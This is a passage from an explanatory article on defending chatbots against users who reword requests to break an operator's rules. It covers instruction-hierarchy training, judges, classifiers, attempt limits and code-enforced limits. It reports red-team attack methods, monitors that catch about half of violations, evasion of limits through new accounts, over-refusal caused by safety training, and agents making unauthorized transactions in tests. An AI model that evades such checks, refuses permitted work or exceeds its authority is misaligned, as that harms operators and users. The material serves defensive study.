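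## Tests of remedies: training, filters and limits in code

Blocking one wording leaves a user free to try another, so developers and operators have looked for remedies that don't require them to predict what people will type. Hardening is the easiest remedy, but it changes only the text of the system prompt. A developer can also train the model to prioritize the system prompt and the user's request differently, and either company can add a second model that checks messages or limit how often a user may try. An operator can enforce some rules with ordinary code, which works the same way however a customer words the request.

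### Training a model to rank instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow it. They included compatible instructions in the training as well as conflicting ones, because a model that learned only to resist users would also ignore reasonable requests.

For the compatible examples, a model wrote requests with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them up. The researchers put the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to reply as if it had received the whole request at once. For the conflicting examples, a model wrote system prompts with rules, such as never giving legal advice, and user messages designed to trick a chatbot into breaking them. The training target was usually the reply the model would have given without the user's instruction,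 or one that already followed the rule. If no useful reply was possible, the target was a refusal.

This work included the shop's problem from the start. In one example, a user asks a car sales chatbot to explain the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The system prompt doesn't forbid this, but Wallace and colleagues count the request as misaligned because it has nothing to do with selling cars.

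The training improved robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data. It also worked much better than describing the hierarchy in a system message. But the trained model refused harmless questions about its system prompt more often, as well as harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues expected the model, which is now obsolete, to remain vulnerable to strong attacks.

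#### Rewards that a program can check

Newer methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, built their training set, IH-Challenge, from rules simple enough for a short program to check, such as including a certain word or never revealing a PIN.

They define the correct behavior by starting with the set of all possible replies and narrowing it one role at a time, from the highest priority to the lowest. If B is the set of replies still allowed and C is the set that the next role's instructions accept, then

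B_new = B ∩ C if some reply is in both sets, and B_new = B otherwise

The model therefore follows a lower-priority instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-priority one. In the shop's case, B contains replies about its products. No reply in B satisfies a plain request for a sorting program, so the model should ignore that request. The formula doesn't settle ambiguous requests, such as the one for a script that sorts the catalog by price, because the contents of B depend on how one reads the rule.

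During training, an attacking model wrote the conflicting messages. It had a fixed number of tries and revised its message based on whether the target model followed the rule. This process automated prompt golfing, which got harder as the target model improved.

Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini before and after the training. The attackers revised their messages as they went, and for most targets, those who succeeded shared a $510 bounty.

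| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks with a success | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with an output monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

If every attempt had these average chances, a user who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 14% of the time before training and 4% after it. The test tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks, so the training might protect an operator's own rules less well. But it also helped with other rules, raising robustness from 83% to 95% in a set of conversations where the user's messages conflicted with the developer's.

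The trained model did slightly worse in ordinary use. Its win rate in chats against an older OpenAI model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%, and its score on a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

Training, like a safety prompt, can make a model refuse more requests of every kind. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues included training tasks with harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted a refusal as a failure. Without those tasks, average robustness was slightly higher (95.7% instead of 94.1%), but the score for handling permitted requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety tests from 77.3% to 61.3%.

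#### Training or a reminder

In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about which instruction has priority before they answer. Their training set, VerIH, has 7,192 examples, half of which contain conflicting instructions. In one of these, the system prompt requires at least eight highlighted passages and the user asks for no special formatting. A program checks whether the reply follows the system prompt's rule.

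They also tested a short hint in the system prompt, telling the model to think about how the two messages relate and to put the system prompt first if they conflict. These are the scores on IHEval's conflict tests, with reasoning switched on:

| Model | No hint | Hint | Hint and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
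| Qwen3.6-35B | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |

The training added 17 to 23 percentage points for the three older models but only 1.5 for Qwen3.6-35B, which gained nearly 20 points from the hint alone. IHEval had found that a general statement of the hierarchy made no noticeable difference to the models of early 2025. Perhaps a stronger model can already work out the right priority and needs only a reminder, which any operator can provide. The improvement may also depend on the reasoning that the hint explicitly asks for.

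The training method also mattered. When Zheng and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-8B to imitate a larger model's reasoning and answers, it got better at ranking instructions but substantially worse at general reasoning. Guo and colleagues criticize VerIH's conflicts as fixed and less adversarial than their own, and think its tasks are more likely to teach a model to refuse too much.

#### Judges that prefer the wrong reply

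A program can check whether a reply contains a word, but not whether the reply is about laptops. For rules like the shop's, developers often use a judge model to score replies, and the judge may also get the priority wrong.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' rankings of replies with human annotators' verdicts. It measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which, if there are no ties, is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. A judge that guesses scores about 0, and one that always prefers the worse reply scores −1.

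On conflicts from IHEval, 14 of the 16 judges scored below zero. GLM-4.6 had the lowest score, −0.568, which would mean it ranked about 78% of pairs the wrong way round. The only positive scores were GPT-5-mini's 0.211 and Gemini 3 Flash's 0.161. In one example, the system prompt required three bullet points marked with asterisks, and the user asked for five marked with dashes. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash both chose the reply that obeyed the user. Gemini 3 Flash identified the conflict but judged it more useful to follow the user's latest message.

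To see how such a judge could teach the wrong priority, suppose a developer turns its choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method in which

P(judge prefers reply A to reply B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two replies. If the judge prefers, 78% of the time, the reply that obeys the user, that reply's reward is higher by ln(0.78/0.22), or about 1.27. Training raises the probability of replies with higher rewards, so the model would learn to put users above operators, and more training would make this worse.

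Wen and colleagues didn't train a model this way, so the danger is inferred from how the judges ranked replies. Only about 50 instructions in the benchmark came from IHEval, and the judges' main task was to compare overall quality. Across all the tests involving system prompts, judges did better when they were given a checklist of requirements and scored each one separately. GLM-4.6's correlation was 0.409 with a checklist and 0.189 without one. A developer who uses a judge should therefore probably tell it which instruction has priority.

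*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) avoids judges. It pairs two text-processing instructions and runs a Python program for each to produce a correct reply. Training can then favor the reply that follows the higher-priority instruction. The method only works for tasks that a program can carry out, so it can't directly teach a model where a topic ends.

#### Marking the source of every token

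In ordinary chat software, only a few markers show who wrote a message. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, point out that this signal may fade in a long text, and they attach the source to every token instead. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Their method adds a second list for the token's source:

input = e_token + e_source

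Wu and colleagues tested a method that labels each piece of text as coming from the system prompt, the user, outside data or the model's own output. The software assigns the label, so a user can't change it by typing. For a model whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers, the labels add only 16,384 numbers, whose values the model learns during training. On small Llama models, the method raised average robustness by up to 18.68% in tests that included attacks by users. The tests covered only single exchanges, so they don't show whether the benefit would last through a series of rewordings.

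*ASIDE* (2025) makes a bigger change to the embeddings. It splits the embedding of every data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so a word in a web page has a different embedding from the same word in an instruction. The method addresses prompt injection more than prompt golfing, because the shop's rule and the customer's request are both instructions, and separating instructions from data doesn't rank the rule above the request.

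The protection such marks can give depends on what happens to them inside the model. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that position and ordinary markers can't guarantee that instructions stay separate from data. A guarantee would require a tag that users can't write and no later layer can alter. Wu and colleagues add theirs only at the start, and later layers may respond more to a text's style than to its label, as Ye and colleagues found with ordinary role tags. Even a permanent tag would only show which text came from the customer, and wouldn't settle what the shop's rule covers.

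#### Near-perfect scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 99.99% on tests of the instruction hierarchy. In these tests, an automated attacker called GPT-Red plays a user who tries to override instructions from the operator or from OpenAI. A customer whose attempts each had a 0.01% chance of success would need about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

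That calculation is probably much too optimistic for a shop. OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of attacker, and a model can do better against attacks like those it was trained on. The score is also an average over individual attempts, so a few weak rules could account for most of the failures. At 99.99%, the test can no longer show whether one model is better than another.

The system card also shows how much the result depends on the attacks used. Astra scored 99.79% on OpenAI's own tests of instructions planted in outside content, which would put the chance of at least one successful attack in 15 independent attempts at about 3%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the estimate for 15 attempts was 8.5%, still far lower than the 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

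*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that training a model to follow the hierarchy requires access to its internals, so an operator that rents a closed model can't do it. The operator can instead choose a model whose developer has done the training, and add its own defenses.

### Checking messages with a second model

A classifier can check either the customer's message or the chatbot's reply before it is delivered. A classifier that checks messages has the same difficulty as the chatbot, because a reworded request may no longer look like a request for a program. Checking replies avoids much of this problem, because a reply that breaks the rule contains a sorting program whether the customer asked politely, gave a reason or mentioned a laptop.

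Rewording can still affect the reply, for instance if a user asks for the answer in an unusual form or in parts that each look harmless. But the request then has to get past both the chatbot and the classifier and still produce a useful answer.

In Guo and colleagues' tests, the output monitor was a second copy of the trained model. It read the conversation and rated from 1 to 5 whether the reply followed the instruction hierarchy. It roughly halved the success rate per attempt, so it seems to have caught only about half the violations. A wording that misleads a model may well mislead a copy of it too, so a different model might catch more.

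Adding more checks doesn't always help. Having a second model rewrite the reply made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust with only a slight loss of capability, and so did repeating the operator's instruction after the user's message. On the trained version, extra defenses added little robustness and reduced capability more, and some made both worse. However, the monitor slowed down an attacking model that trained against the chatbot.

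In Kariyappa and Suh's tests, GPT-5.3 sometimes broke a rule even after its own check had flagged a conflict. A program that withheld every flagged reply would have stopped those attacks, but it would also have withheld legitimate replies that were flagged by mistake.

#### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters for a narrow set of dangerous requests, mainly about weapons. The company wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model used it to generate training examples in many styles and languages. One filter checks the user's message, and another checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

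Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. A later version, built for practical use, increased refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's successor system, which reads each reply together with the conversation because some replies look harmless in isolation. The system therefore takes the request's wording into account again, but the conversation can also reveal what a harmless-looking reply is for. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute. The system uses a fortieth of the compute that the
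second classifier would need alone, and it refuses about 0.05% of real traffic.

Even at these low rates, a shop's filter can block more legitimate replies than violations. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 requests are off-topic and that three of these get an answer. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.38% of legitimate replies would stop about 38 of them to prevent at most three violations. At 0.05%, it would wrongly stop about five. Off-topic requests are also harder to define than requests about weapons, so a topic filter would probably make more mistakes than Anthropic's.

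### Responding to repeated attempts

All of these checks treat an attempt much the same whether it is a user's first or fiftieth. An operator can also limit the number of attempts, which reduces the chance of success without having to judge the wording. But users can get around a limit by opening more accounts. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success and each account allows five attempts, a customer who opens four accounts instead of one raises their overall chance from 14% to 46%. Many shops also let visitors use the chatbot without an account.

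A limit on each conversation is weaker still, because a new chat resets it, and Deshmukh and colleagues found that most rewording spans several chats. Counting requests by account or internet address would catch more rewording, but people can change accounts, and an office or school may share one address.

#### Changing the threshold for one user

The operator or developer can also use a person's earlier requests to decide how cautious the model should be. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more readily when a user is flagged as potentially high risk. The company also has a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations, and tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence.

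Lowering the refusal threshold only for users with suspicious histories limits the increase in wrongful refusals. In the earlier example of a shop that rewrote its system prompt, a lower threshold raised wrongful refusals from 16% to 31%. If the shop applied it only to the 1% of users with the most suspicious histories, and their legitimate requests were typical, wrongful refusals would rise by about 0.15 percentage points overall. A flagged user could return to the normal threshold by opening a new account, unless the operator could link the two accounts.

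#### A defense that learns from each refusal

In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) tested a defense that changes as the attempts arrive. A small model rewrites every request before it reaches the chatbot. They first trained this model to recover the plain request from a disguised one, then rewarded it when the chatbot refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones.

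During use, the system treats any request that the chatbot refuses as harmful and updates the rewriter to make such refusals more likely. A long series of similar attempts could push the updates too far in one direction. To prevent this, the researchers split each update *g* into a part that points the same way as recent updates and a part that is new:

g′ = 0.01 · g_same + g_new

So the repeated part keeps only 1% of its strength. When Kaneko and colleagues removed this step, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded about 11 percentage points more often.

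The table shows success rates for one of their attacks, in which GPT-4 rewords a harmful request up to 20 times after seeing the replies:

| Chatbot | No defense | Rewriter without updates | Rewriter with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 43% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 88% | 58% | 32% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98% | 61% | 31% |

The updates clearly helped, and by the researchers' measure the replies to harmless requests didn't get worse. All users share one rewriter, so opening a new account doesn't undo the updates. But the effect could be much weaker in practice, where one person's rewordings might be scattered among thousands of other customers' messages. The test data contained about one harmful request for every two harmless ones.

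The assumption that refused requests are harmful would also cause problems for a shop. If the chatbot wrongly refuses a question about which laptop can run a programming tool, the system would learn to refuse similar questions, and each time a customer tried to explain, it could reinforce the mistake. Kaneko and colleagues tested only harmful requests, not operators' rules. They acknowledge that the continual updates need extra computing, which could burden services that must answer quickly.

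### Putting the limit outside the model

Suppose the shop's chatbot is allowed to offer discounts of up to 10%. If that limit exists only in the system prompt, a customer can keep arguing for 40%. If the checkout program rejects any discount above 10%, the chatbot may still agree to 40%, but the customer won't get it.

The program should also get its facts from the shop's own records. If the discount is only for returning customers and the checkout relies on the chatbot to say who qualifies, a new customer can get the 10% by persuading the chatbot that they've ordered before. The program can prevent this by checking the order history itself.

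If the chatbot can search the order database only with the logged-in customer's permissions, it can't retrieve anyone else's orders. The operator can also give the chatbot a fixed list of actions, such as finding a product, checking an order and starting a return. A user might persuade it to choose the wrong action, but not to perform one that isn't on the list.

Operators don't need a guardrail to protect a secret if they never give it to the model. Most Gandalf players could get past a one-sentence rule against revealing the password, but only because the password was in the system prompt. The *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, a list of common risks from a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, advises operators to keep passwords and other credentials out of system prompts and not to let the model decide permissions.

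Limits on actions don't control what the chatbot writes, so it could still promise a 40% discount that the checkout refuses. The Air Canada case shows that a company can be responsible for its chatbot's promises. The shop can reduce this risk by having a program insert prices and terms from its database, and by blocking replies that offer a discount that isn't in the database.

#### The limit to the shop's products

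No such program can fully enforce the rule to discuss only the shop's products, because whether a reply is about those products depends on its meaning. Code can approximate the rule, for example by removing anything formatted as a computer program from the chatbot's replies. This would block most sorting programs, but also a command that a customer needs to set up a new laptop, and it would let a history essay through.

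The shop could enforce the rule completely by having the chatbot choose from prewritten replies. No rewording would then produce a sorting program, because none of the replies would contain one. But the chatbot could no longer compare two laptops for a particular customer's needs, which may be why the shop wanted a language model.

If the shop keeps free-form answers, it needs either the chatbot or a classifier to judge whether each reply is on topic. Both make mistakes, and a user can look for those mistakes by rewording requests. The shop can still make a successful rewording less valuable by limiting the length of replies and the number of messages per visitor.

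### When a prompt rule is enough

A rule in the system prompt is a poor way to protect money or private data, because a persistent user may eventually get around it. Such rules are still reasonable where a failure would do little harm. They take minutes to write, add almost nothing to the cost of a reply, and work on most people, who either don't ask for anything off-topic or give up after a refusal.

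Suppose the shop's chatbot sends 100,000 replies a month at one cent each. If customers make 1,000 off-topic requests and 50 of them succeed, those 50 answers cost the shop 50 cents. A filter that needed 23.7% more computing, as Anthropic's earlier classifiers did, would add $237 to the monthly bill of $1,000. It would also turn away some customers with legitimate questions, and losing one laptop sale could cost the shop more than years of off-topic answers.

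The same failure rate would be unacceptable for other rules. If each of the 50 successes were an improper discount worth $50, the shop would lose $2,500 a month, and customers would have a strong reason to keep trying and to share what worked. Code that checks discounts at checkout would prevent this loss for little more than the cost of writing it.

OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces with and without a policy in their instructions on when to ask the user for approval. The policy reduced the rate of unauthorized transactions in the relevant tests from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI designed these tasks to cause mistakes, so the rates would be lower in ordinary work, and the tests didn't measure persistent rewording. Because the policy didn't prevent every error, a company that must prevent every unauthorized payment would still need its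 payment system to require approval.
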